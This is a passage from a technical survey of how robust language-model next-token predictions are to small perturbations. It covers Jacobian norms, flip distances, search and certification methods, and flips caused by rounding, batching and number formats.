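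At a perturbation length of 0.1, directions with larger singular values produced larger changes, as the derivative predicts. At $10^{-10}$, perturbations grew by similar factors in directions with very different singular values. Even smaller perturbations often left every bit of the final hidden state unchanged. Islam and colleagues describe an avalanche in the early layers, in which a tiny perturbation is either rounded away or sets off further rounding differences that grow from layer to layer.

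For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian's singular values ranged from 615 down to almost zero. Yet the largest perturbation that left the final hidden state unchanged was close to $10^{-10}$ in all 4,096 directions. At this scale, rounding determines whether the hidden state changes, and the Jacobian has almost no influence. Using 16-bit or 64-bit numbers shifted the threshold but did not remove it.

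Islam and colleagues call this behaviour chaotic and report sensitivities in the millions. These figures come from dividing by extremely small lengths, so they don't mean that the output moved far. When they applied a range of tiny perturbations to Llama, the final hidden state moved by about 0.0001 on one set of prompts and 0.015 on another. The average margins were above 0.5 and hardly changed.

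Near a tie, however, tiny changes can flip the prediction. Islam and colleagues constructed an input whose top two logits were almost equal and mapped the prediction on a grid with steps of $10^{-10}$. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different predictions, and each map contained roughly 800 separate patches. The decision boundary is not smooth at this scale, so an epsilon-to-flip of $10^{-9}$ would have little meaning in 32-bit arithmetic.

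The derivative still describes the average response. In a single run, the measured sensitivity along the top direction was above 900, well over the Jacobian's true singular value of 615. Averaged over 100 runs with small random perturbations added, it settled near 600 because most of the rounding noise cancelled. Anyone who checks a Jacobian by perturbing the input therefore needs steps well above the rounding noise but short enough that curvature has little effect.

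### How soon linearity fails in steering

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state to make a model express more of some concept. An online post, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, measured how far one can push before the effect stops being proportional to the push. Let $a$, $b$ and $c_3$ be the first, second and third derivatives of the model's loss (its next-token prediction error) along the steering direction. The predicted radius is the largest push $\alpha$ for which

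$$\tfrac12|b|\,\alpha + \tfrac16|c_3|\,\alpha^2 \;\leq\; \tau\,|a|.$$

The default tolerance $\tau$ is 0.5, so the second- and third-order terms together stay below half the size of the linear term. The test covered eight small models, two of which were not transformers, with 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding directions. Where the radius could be resolved, the predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. Derivatives at the starting point therefore give some information about how far they can be extrapolated. It is less clear whether the higher derivatives add much information beyond the slope, since only the Gemma model had enough data to show a gain.

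Linearity had usually failed by the standard push, which adds the steering vector once at full length. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, the share of inputs that failed the linearity test ranged from 52 to 100%, with a median of 92%. In a related test on three model families, the linear estimate captured only 23 to 47% of an intervention's effect.

Steering vectors are much longer than rounding errors because they are meant to change behaviour, and the post measured loss instead of the margin. Its results are a reason for caution about flip distances as long as a typical steering vector. A second-order estimate does not reliably solve this problem. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which analyses the curvature of steering in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, cautions that higher-order terms may dominate for large pushes.

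### Flips inside the estimated radius

Du and Ma tested the linearised flip distance most directly, using a continuous diffusion language model called ELF. ELF generates all tokens in parallel. It starts with random vectors for all positions, removes the noise in steps, and then passes the vectors through the whole network to turn them into tokens. Because this last pass is nonlinear, the flip distance can only be estimated.

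For each token, Du and Ma used the linearised flip distance as the radius, but considered only the two strongest rivals. They then perturbed the vectors by four amounts, either along the gradient towards the top rival or in a random direction. They did this in eleven settings, using the released model and versions they had retrained.

Of the 198 gradient-direction perturbations shorter than the radius, 27 (14%) flipped the prediction, so the radius does not guarantee that smaller perturbations leave the prediction unchanged. The 14% is not a reliable failure rate, because many of the perturbations came from the same sequences. Curvature may not explain all 27 flips, because the radius was calculated from only two rival tokens and a third could have been closer.

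A radius that fails as a guarantee can still rank predictions by how easily they flip. Du and Ma measured this with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random flip above a random non-flip, where 0.5 is chance level. In the nine gradient-direction settings that contained both flips and non-flips, the score based on the radius had an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for the raw margin. The radius score also included the length of each perturbation, which the raw margin did not. When Du and Ma added this information to the margin, dividing by the gradient still improved AUROC in all nine settings, but only by 0.004 to 0.075, and four of the nine confidence intervals included zero.

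The gradient gave no consistent improvement for random directions, and in five of the eleven settings no random perturbation flipped a prediction. The gradient helped when the perturbation followed the direction used to calculate the radius, but the gain was small even in this case, which is the most favourable one for the measure.

Another of their experiments shows how much an error's direction matters when its length is fixed. They rounded each vector coarsely, to three levels per coordinate, and only 58 to 70% of ELF's token choices stayed the same. When they changed the rounding error's direction but kept its length, more than 99% did. A few extreme coordinates had set the rounding scale for the whole vector and pushed the error in a harmful direction. Rounding errors this coarse are not random noise, so the average over all directions can badly underestimate their effect.

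The warning about guarantees also applies to autoregressive models, the usual kind that predict one token at a time, because their earlier layers are nonlinear too and the radius calculation doesn't limit the curvature. ELF's figures don't carry over, because its decoder reads a whole sequence of vectors at once and was trained on noisy versions of them, and the version that Du and Ma retrained has only 105 million parameters. At the final hidden state of an autoregressive model, the linearised distance is exact if it includes every rival. There is also some encouraging evidence for small changes. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), a first-order estimate of the flip rate came within about 10% of the measured rate for the median case in each set of texts. A separate test on autoregressive models is needed to show whether the gradient from earlier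 layers improves on the margin.

### Two other matrices called Jacobians

Two recent methods use matrices that are also called Jacobians but don't measure local sensitivity.

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden writes each operation in a network as $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. He freezes every $A(x)$ at its value for one prompt and differentiates the resulting network. The matrices this produces, called the detached Jacobian, reproduce the model's final output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ when multiplied by the prompt's embeddings.

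The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows how a detached derivative differs from the true one. Suppose we write it as $x\cdot x$ and hold the first factor fixed at $x = 3$. The detached derivative is then 3, and multiplying it by the input gives the correct output, $3\times3 = 9$. The true derivative is 6, and $6\times3 = 18$ is not the output. But the true derivative gives a better estimate of how the output changes. If $x$ rises to 3.1, the output is 9.61. Using the true derivative gives an estimate of 9.6, while using the detached one gives 9.3.

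Golden says that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the given input, not in its neighbourhood, although the title of an earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), suggests the opposite. A small norm of the detached Jacobian is not evidence that a prediction is robust, because freezing the attention weights, gates and normalisation leaves out how a perturbation would change them.

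The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from true derivatives. For each layer, it takes the Jacobian from a hidden state to the final hidden states at the same and later positions, and averages it over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by this average and then applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output, at the same position or later ones.

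The lens averages Jacobians over prompts to remove what is specific to any one prompt, but a measure of local robustness needs to keep that information. Averaging also hides sensitivity, because derivatives from different prompts can cancel. If 1,000 Jacobians had the same Frobenius norm but were otherwise unrelated, the norm of their average would be about 1/32 of their individual norm. We also can't read a margin from the lens's word scores. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), which uses the lens to compare how models represent dangerous requests before and after compression, points out that the lens's output is not a prediction of the next token.

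## Computing the measures on large models

Neither measure requires the full logit Jacobian, which is large and slow to compute. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the Jacobian at one position has 525 million entries and takes up 2.1 GB at 32 bits per entry. One such matrix fits on a graphics card, but storing one for each of 1,000 prompts would take 2.1 TB. Computing a single matrix row by row takes 128,256 backward passes.

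### Products with the Jacobian

Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients during training, can multiply a Jacobian by a vector without forming the Jacobian. A vector-Jacobian product starts from a vector $u$ with one entry per logit and returns $u^\top J$. It requires one forward pass, which stores the activations, and one backward pass. A Jacobian-vector product starts from a direction $v$ in the hidden state and returns $Jv$, the first-order change in all the logits. It propagates the perturbation forward along with the activations, so it needs no backward pass.

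If $u$ has a 1 for one token and zeros elsewhere, the first product is one row of the Jacobian. The second product can give one column in the same way, so computing the full matrix takes less computation with 4,096 columns than with 128,256 rows. Some software only supports backward passes, but *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) shows how to get $Jv$ from two of them. The first computes $J^\top d$ for a dummy vector $d$. The second differentiates the dot product of $J^\top d$ and $v$ with respect to $d$, which gives $Jv$ because $J^\top d$ is linear in $d$.

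An earlier vector affects the logits only through the final hidden state $h$. Its logit Jacobian is therefore $WA$, where $A$ is the Jacobian of $h$ with respect to that vector. $A$ has only 4,096 rows and columns and takes up 67 MB. The Frobenius norm follows from

$$\lVert WA\rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(A^\top (W^\top W)\,A\right),$$

where $W^\top W$ is also a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which we compute once per model. Subtracting the average row from $W$ beforehand gives the centred norm.

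Forming $A$ still takes 4,096 backward passes, one for each dimension of $h$. *Jacobian Scopes* avoids this by taking one direction $v$ at a time and treating $v^\top h$ as if it were a training loss, so a single backward pass gives its gradient at every token position. Setting $v$ to the row difference for a rival gives the gradients required for the linearised flip distance.

For one example on an NVIDIA RTX A4000, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069. The backward pass was fast because it skipped the gradients of the model's parameters. At that speed, computing $A$ would take almost two minutes, and computing the logit Jacobian row by row almost an hour. The models in the paper have 1 to 4 billion parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model would be slower.

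The paper also tested whether the scores identify tokens that matter. It replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of input tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting drops in the correct next token's log-probability into one number. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, this number was 1.30 when $v$ was the correct token's row and 0.26 when the tokens were chosen at random. It was 1.32 when $v$ was the direction to which the whole output distribution is most sensitive, a choice that doesn't use the correct answer. Zeroing an embedding is a large perturbation, so the test is better evidence for the ranking of tokens than for the size of the linear estimate.

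### Random probes for the Frobenius norm

A random vector is enough to estimate the Frobenius norm. As the section on Jacobian norms showed, the squared gain in a random direction of length 1 averages $\lVert J\rVert_F^2/D$. If the entries of $v$ are instead independent standard normal numbers, its squared length averages $D$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Jv\rVert^2 = \lVert J\rVert_F^2.$$

To estimate the squared norm, we average $\lVert Jv\rVert^2$ over $n$ such probes. The error depends on the singular values $\sigma_i$. Along the singular directions, $\lVert Jv\rVert^2$ becomes $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 g_i^2$, where the $g_i$ are again independent standard normal numbers. Each $g_i^2$ has variance 2, so the relative standard error of the average is

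$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2} \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With 100 probes, the relative standard error is at most 14% for the squared norm, or about 7% for the norm itself. The error is largest when the Jacobian has a single dominant singular value, because the result of each probe then depends almost entirely on one random number.

Trained language models are fairly close to this worst case. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three models on 1,000 text samples and multiplied them across layers. They measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the squared norm. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Estimating the squared norm of the full product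 with 100 probes therefore gives a relative error of at least 5%. Much of this concentration comes from training, which reduced the effective rank across all layers of OLMo 3 7B from 326 to 42.

Random probes are best for rough estimates. Guaranteeing a standard error of 1% in the norm would take 5,000 probes, more than the 4,096 products that give the exact answer.

The probes can also go on the output side. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes both versions. The error limit is the same, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. Output probes suit language models because one backward pass samples the Jacobians of all input positions at once. To estimate the centred norm, we subtract each probe's mean from its entries before the backward pass.

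Hoffman and colleagues use output probes of length 1, so they must multiply the result by the number of outputs. Their algorithm includes this factor, but one of their printed formulas omits it and would give a norm 358 times too small for Llama 3. One probe per image was enough during training because the errors largely cancelled across batches of 100 images, and training took about 1.3 times as much computation. The errors don't cancel this way when we compare individual prompts, and a single probe can have a standard error of 141% in the squared norm.

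*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) avoids computing derivatives by adding Gaussian noise with a small variance $\sigma^2$ to the input and dividing the average squared change in the output by $\sigma^2$. With $n$ noise vectors, this takes $n+1$ forward passes, and it saves the memory that a backward pass needs. As with any finite step, curvature distorts the result if the noise is too large, and rounding errors distort it if the noise is too small.

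### Power iteration for the spectral norm

The spectral norm requires the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. Power iteration finds it as follows:

1. Start from a random direction $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $u = Jv$ with a Jacobian-vector product.
3. Compute $w = J^\top u$ with a vector-Jacobian product.
4. Rescale $w$ to length 1, use it as the new $v$, and repeat from step 2.

Each round multiplies the component along singular direction $i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so the component with the largest singular value grows relative to the others. In the "capital of France" example from the previous section, the two largest singular values were 615.3 and 386.9. Their squared ratio is 0.40, so ten rounds shrink the second component about 10,000-fold relative to the first. If the two values are within 1% of each other, the direction converges slowly, but the estimated norm is soon accurate because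 both directions give almost the same value.

The length of $Jv$ never exceeds the spectral norm, so stopping early gives too small a value. Dividing by this value to guarantee a flip distance makes the guaranteed distance too long.

Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds, or 100 products, for the attention Jacobian of a whole sequence. That matrix is far too large to store, since it would take up 67 terabytes for 1,000 tokens with 4,096 dimensions each.

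### One block at a time

For the other blocks, Jaca and colleagues computed exact Jacobians. They ran the model normally, saved each block's input, and differentiated each block separately. Feed-forward and normalisation blocks process each token independently, so each token needs only a square matrix as wide as the hidden state, and the software can handle several tokens at a time.

They also derived a shortcut for the feed-forward block that requires no differentiation. It estimates the average squared gain in a random direction from the norms of the three weight matrices and the average squares of two sets of activations. The estimates tracked the exact values through the network, except in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens raised the measured average.

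The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the blocks' Jacobians. Its norm is at most the product of their norms, and it reaches that limit only if each block's most amplified output direction is also the next block's most sensitive input direction. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next and found about as much overlap as random directions would give. The product of the norms is therefore likely to be a large overestimate.

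If the perturbation is at the last position, multiplying that position's own Jacobians gives the full Jacobian, since later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. For a perturbation at an earlier token, the calculation must also include the positions in between.

Jaca and colleagues tested the linear approximation with finite perturbations. In the middle layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the size of the disturbance grew as the size of the initial perturbation to the power of 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 means exact proportionality. The relationship did not hold for very small perturbations because of 16-bit rounding.

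### Exact calculations at the final hidden state

At the final hidden state, both the Token Constraint Bound and epsilon-to-flip take only a forward pass and one or two extra multiplications by $W$. For the bound, Liu and colleagues evaluate their closed form, $\sum_i p_i^2\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2$, directly from the probabilities. The fastest way is to compute $\mu = W^\top p$ and then expand the square:

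$$\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2 = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 - 2\,w_i^\top\mu + \lVert\mu\rVert^2.$$

This expansion can lose precision for confident predictions, because the average row $\mu$ then nearly equals the top token's row and the formula subtracts nearly equal numbers. In the arithmetic example from the section on the Token Constraint Bound, the largest bound was 49,450, which corresponds to a squared norm of about $4\times10^{-10}$. If the rows have a length of around 1, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are more than 100 times larger than that. Subtracting $\mu$ from the top token's row before squaring reduces the problem, and 64-bit arithmetic solves it.

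Epsilon-to-flip at the final hidden state takes five steps:

1. Run the model once and take the hidden state $h$ after the final normalisation.
2. Compute $z = Wh$ in 32-bit arithmetic, find the top token $k$, and calculate its margin over every other token.
3. Compute $Ww_k$ and combine it with the lengths of the rows to get the distance from $w_k$ to every other row.
4. Divide each margin by the corresponding distance and take the smallest result. The token $j$ that gives it is the nearest rival.
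5. Move $h$ slightly further than this distance along $w_j - w_k$ and check that $j$ becomes the top prediction.

The extra multiplication in step 3 adds only about 7% to the compute needed to process one token with an 8-billion-parameter model, so there is no reason to approximate or to consider only the most likely rivals.

### Gradients for the strongest rivals

Computing the linearised flip distance from an earlier layer takes one backward pass per rival token. Checking the 20 strongest rivals takes one forward pass and 20 backward passes, and checking the whole vocabulary would again take more than 128,000 backward passes.

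We are not sure how many rival tokens we need to check. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, applied DeepFool to a model that reads images of handwriting and outputs tokens. The nearest boundary was almost always the one with the second most likely token, so they considered only that token. This may not carry over to large language models, because their model had 62 million parameters, they perturbed pixels, and a page of handwriting usually has one right transcription, whereas ordinary text often has several plausible next words.

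Results on compressed language models suggest more caution, because a first-order formula missed some of the flips. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, the formula counted a median of 92% of all flips when compression changed the output distribution very little, and 87% over a wider range. The paper attributes the missed flips to cases where a third token overtakes the most likely one.

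We can rule out many rivals without computing their gradients. Let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of $A$, the Jacobian from the perturbed vector to the final hidden state. By the same argument as in the sharper guarantee from Tsuzuku and colleagues, the linearised flip distance for rival $j$ is at least

$$\frac{m_j}{\sigma\,\lVert w_k-w_j\rVert}.$$

After computing the exact gradients for a few rivals, we can discard every token for which this value exceeds the shortest distance found. Since power iteration approaches $\sigma$ from below, it is safer to raise its estimate by a few per cent before discarding any tokens. The rule discards fewer tokens when $A$ stretches one direction much more than the rest, which Fernando and Guitchounts' results suggest is common. If we have already computed $A$, we don't need the rule, because multiplying $A^\top$ by the row differences gives the gradients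 for the whole vocabulary.

### Searching for the smallest flip

DeepFool repeats the linearised calculation until the top prediction changes. Each step moves to where the linear estimate at the current point predicts a tie with the nearest rival $j$:

$$v \leftarrow v - \frac{m_j(v)}{\lVert\nabla m_j(v)\rVert^2}\,\nabla m_j(v).$$

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that this typically takes fewer than four steps on modern image classifiers. They also found that the resulting perturbation is usually longer than necessary, even if its direction is kept fixed. Many still flipped the prediction when shortened by almost 10%.

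Their improved method, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection. Once DeepFool has found a flip at $v$, starting from $v_0$, the method keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along the current gradient:

$$v \leftarrow v_0 + \frac{(v-v_0)^\top\nabla m_j(v)}{\lVert\nabla m_j(v)\rVert^2}\,\nabla m_j(v).$$

It then runs DeepFool again from the new point.

For example, in the two-token model from the first section, DeepFool moves from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), a distance of 0.71. The gradient there is (0, −2), so the projection keeps only the vertical part of the perturbation and moves to (1, 1.5). The next DeepFool step reaches (0.95, 1.6), which flips the prediction at a distance of 0.60 from the start. Another round reduces the distance to 0.58, which matches the true minimum to two decimal places.

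SuperDeepFool found shorter perturbations than DeepFool on an image classifier, but needed 32 gradient computations instead of 14. Projecting once after each flip was more effective than projecting several times in a row, possibly because repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

A slower method fixes a radius and searches for a flip within it. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point within the radius, takes small steps that reduce the margin, and moves the point back whenever it leaves the radius. If the search finds a flip, we try a smaller radius, and otherwise a larger one. Ten radii with ten starting points and 50 steps each take 5,000 forward and backward passes, or about eight minutes at the speed measured for *Jacobian Scopes*. Beerens and Higham also used the Carlini–Wagner method, which minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus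 a penalty for any margin that remains. This method needs no fixed radius, but its result depends on the weight of the penalty.

Every search should end with a bisection along the line from the original point to the flipped point it found. We test the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different top predictions, and repeat. Ten forward passes narrow the interval about 1,000-fold. In the previous section's flat-region example, the linear estimate was 14.8 and the true distance was 1. DeepFool's first step would jump far past the border and stop there because the prediction had changed. Bisection would then bring the result back to 1. The prediction can change several times along a line, so it helps to test a few evenly spaced points first and bisect the first interval where the prediction changes.

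Bisection along random directions needs no gradients. Islam and colleagues used an exponential search to find a perturbation long enough to change the hidden state, then bisected to find the largest one that left it unchanged. The same procedure can find where the top prediction changes. It gives some information about robustness to random noise but very little about the worst direction. With a single flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions, the shortest flipping perturbation found along 100 random lines is typically about 24 times as long as the shortest in any direction. With 10,000 lines, it is still about 16 times as long.

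### What a search or a certificate proves

Finding a perturbation that flips the prediction gives an upper limit on epsilon-to-flip. A failed search doesn't establish a lower limit, because it may have missed such a perturbation. A lower limit requires a certificate, which proves that no perturbation below some size flips the prediction.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) computes such certificates for small language models. Every coordinate of every input embedding may change by up to a fixed radius. The method represents all these inputs as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1, and computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from them. For deeper layers, it linearises the network at the original input, keeps the Jacobian columns with the largest effect, and adds a remainder to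 cover everything dropped, including the linearisation error. If the original top token ranks first throughout the output set, no perturbation within the radius can flip the prediction.

With a radius of 0.002, the method certified 95 of 100 predictions by BERT-tiny, a review classifier with 128-dimensional hidden states. A search for counterexamples flipped two of the other five, leaving three undecided. For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the method certified 45 of 50 next-token predictions at the same radius when it considered only the 20 most likely tokens. With the full vocabulary, it certified only 20 of the 50, mainly because the bound on the remaining 50,000 or so logits was very loose.

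These results are not strict proofs, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the remainder for deeper layers by sampling and then multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. In a small synthetic network, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven limit, so strict certificates would probably cover much smaller radii. They searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and radius and found none, but such searches can miss them. In a test small enough to check every corner of the allowed region, their search missed one change in 24 cases.

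The certified radii are also too small to cover any change of wording. The two closest token embeddings in BERT-tiny differ by 0.030 in at least one coordinate, 15 times the radius of 0.002. A typical token's nearest neighbour is 0.106 away. Certification also takes longer on larger models, with each prediction taking 0.7 seconds for BERT-tiny and about 18 seconds for GPT-2. For the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, certifying only which token receives the most attention in the second layer took about 45 minutes per input.

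### What goes wrong

Many open models store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.004 apart. Adding 0.001 to an activation of 0.75 therefore leaves it at 0.75. Another 16-bit format, FP16, has a spacing of 0.0005 in this range, which matches the floor that Jaca and colleagues observed. Rounding also affects the margin, because bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and two different logits in this range can round to the same value. Recomputing $Wh$ in 32 bits removes the rounding of the logits, although $h$ still contains the errors from earlier layers.

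Islam and colleagues tested steps so small that even 32-bit arithmetic was too coarse for them, and the median measured sensitivity was exactly zero. A simple check is to repeat the measurement with steps ten times longer and ten times shorter. If the ratio of output change to step length stays roughly the same, it probably reflects the derivative.

Taking the hidden state from the wrong side of the final normalisation is harder to notice, because the code still runs and produces plausible numbers. For the hidden state (3, 4) from the section on Jacobian norms, normalisation divides the length by 3.5, so absolute flip distances before and after it are on very different scales. *Jacobian Scopes* uses the state after normalisation, while Jaca and colleagues record it after each block, before the final normalisation. We can check which state a program returns by multiplying the vector by $W$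 and comparing the result with the model's logits.

Searches that stop early make predictions look more robust than they are. If DeepFool reaches its step limit without a flip, the length of its last perturbation isn't an estimate of epsilon-to-flip. Leaving such cases out of an average removes many of the most robust predictions. It is better to report how many searches failed and how far they went.

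Every experiment needs a control that runs the same unperturbed input several times under the test conditions. If the hidden state or the top token varies between these runs, changes smaller than this variation are not evidence that the perturbation had an effect. The batch size should also stay fixed, because changing it can alter the rounding.

| Method | What it gives | Cost per prediction | Type of result |
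|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form at the final hidden state | Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian | 1 forward pass, 2 products with $W$ | exact |
| Jacobian to the final hidden state | all norms and linearised flip distances | 1 forward, 4,096 backward passes | exact derivative |
| Single vector-Jacobian product | sensitivity along one chosen direction, for every token | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | exact derivative |
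| Random probes | Frobenius norm | 1 forward, $n$ backward passes | estimate |
| Random noise without derivatives | Frobenius norm | $n+1$ forward passes | estimate, affected by curvature and rounding |
| Power iteration, 50 rounds | spectral norm | 100 products | lower limit on the norm |
| Formula at the final hidden state | epsilon-to-flip there | 1 forward pass, 1 product with $W$ | exact |
| Gradients for $r$ rivals | linearised flip distance | 1 forward, $r$ backward passes | estimate, can be too long or too short |
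| DeepFool or SuperDeepFool | epsilon-to-flip at any layer | tens of gradients | upper limit |
| Gradient search with bisection | epsilon-to-flip at any layer | thousands of passes | upper limit |
| Bisection along random directions | distance to a flip under random perturbations | 10 to 20 forward passes per direction | upper limit, very loose |
| Certificate | radius without flips | seconds to minutes, small models only | lower limit |

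All of these methods require the model's hidden states or embeddings, and most also require its weights, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models. However, outsiders can sometimes obtain the margin. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to do this through an interface, such as OpenAI's, that lets users add a bias to a token's logit. A bisection search finds the smallest bias that makes the model output a given rival token, and this bias equals the top token's margin over that rival. (The paper adds the bias to the top token's log-probability to get the rival's, but should subtract it.) Computing the flip distance also requires the length of the margin's gradient, which such an interface doesn't provide.

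## Whether the measures predict flips caused by rounding, batching and compression

Rounding, batching and compression provide the easiest test of a robustness measure. The disturbances they cause occur in practice, are usually small and are unrelated to the prompt's meaning, and researchers can record every prediction that flips. Most researchers have compared these flips only with the margin, so we know much more about how well the margin predicts them than about how well Jacobian norms and flip distances do.

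### What it takes to flip a prediction

Suppose a disturbance changes the logit of each token $j$ by $e_j$. As the section on flip distances mentioned, the top prediction $k$ changes if and only if some rival gains more on it than its margin $m_j$:

$$e_j - e_k > m_j \quad \text{for some } j \neq k.$$

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* proves this for a pair of number formats, except for exact ties, which the software's tie-breaking rule decides. The condition holds for disturbances of any size because it contains no derivative. But checking it requires the changes $e_j$, which we can get only by running the model a second time.

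The left-hand side can't exceed the range of the changes, from the most negative to the most positive, so a margin wider than this range rules out a flip. GPU kernels are low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) uses this fact about margins to explain how a kernel can agree with a reference kernel on more than 98% of prompts and still change the top token on more than 20% of the prompts in one subset. Small logit changes are enough to flip the prediction on prompts with small margins.

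If the disturbance enters at a hidden state, its effect on the margin depends on the gradient. To first order, independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate moves the margin by about $s\lVert\nabla m_j\rVert$. If this product is about the same for all predictions, dividing the margin by it doesn't change their ranking. Noise from the final multiplication by $W$ acts on the logits directly, so the margin alone gives the ranking.

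### Batching

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In GPU software, the order depends on the shape of the matrices, which varies with the number of requests in a batch.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed at every step, so batching caused the differences in the third run. In FP16 arithmetic, batching flipped 62 of 32,640 predictions, or 0.19%. All 62 had a margin below 0.05. Only 4.3% of all predictions had a margin that small, and 4.4% of those flipped.

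They also tested eight properties as predictors of how far batching moves the margin, including batch size, position in the text, the length of the activation vector and the entropy of the output. The typical size of the noise differed by a factor of at most 1.4 between the highest and lowest values of each property. Only the number format had a large effect. BF16, whose values are eight times as far apart as FP16's, had eight times as much noise. In a comparison of formats on one GPU, batching flipped 320 of 32,640 predictions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic.

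The eight properties did not include the gradient or the Jacobian norm, but these results leave little for either to explain. The Jacobian may still have some effect, because the noise was smaller when the activation vector was longer. We would expect this from the Jacobian before the final normalisation, which shrinks as the hidden state grows. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead attribute the link to the model's confidence, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that uncertain steps had shorter vectors and yet less noise.

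Flip rates from batching don't transfer well between set-ups. With texts of 384 tokens in BF16, a batch of 16 changed the margin at 54% of steps, while a batch of 32 never changed it. With 512 tokens, none of the tested batch sizes changed anything, so a test at that length alone would miss the problem.

*MarginGate* (2026) recomputes a step with a slower, deterministic program whenever the margin falls below a threshold, and replaces the token if the result differs. Across five models and three benchmarks, batching flipped 0.3 to 1.3% of steps. Making whole answers reproducible required recomputing 18.56% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.50% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. These shares are far larger than the flip rates because the threshold has to be high enough to catch the worst case, and most near-ties don't flip.

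### Training for larger margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then tried to reduce the number of near-ties. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of the same small model on GSM8K with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max(0,\; M - m),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss, $m$ is the margin over the runner-up and $M$ is a target. The extra term penalises only margins below the target. They set $M$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured noise, so that the top token would survive even if its logit fell by that amount and the runner-up's rose by as much.

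Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this reduced the number of flips from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

The 99.9th percentile of the noise was 0.75 both before and after training, and the smallest margins grew while the largest shrank. Simply scaling up the logits would have increased the noise and widened all the margins.

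The flips that remained had a median margin of 0.125 with either kind of training, and the largest margin was 0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.625 with the penalty. Training therefore changed how often the model comes close to a tie, but not how wide a margin the hardware can overturn. The benefit was limited to the kind of text used in training, and on programming problems the answers diverged slightly more often than before.

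### Changing the number format

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compares runs of the same model in BF16 and FP16, without batching. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, gave different outputs for 59 of 100 GSM8K problems. The paper examines the step where the outputs first differ in each of these 59 problems, and a comparable step in each of the other 41.

| At the measured step | Outputs differ | Outputs agree |
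|---|---|---|
| Length of the hidden-state error in the last layer | 1.022 | 1.135 |
| Length of the logit error | 4.928 | 5.559 |
| Margin | 0.039 | 5.733 |

The errors were slightly smaller where the outputs diverged, while the margins differed by a factor of about 150. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16.

The distance the logits moved did not separate the two groups, which is indirect evidence against the Jacobian norm as a predictor of these flips. A measure based on the gradient of the margin could still do better, since the lengths in the table include movement in every direction.

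*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses Jacobian norms more suitably, taking the spectral norm of each block's Jacobian to estimate how rounding errors grow from layer to layer. Predicting a flip still requires comparing the size of the estimated error with a margin.

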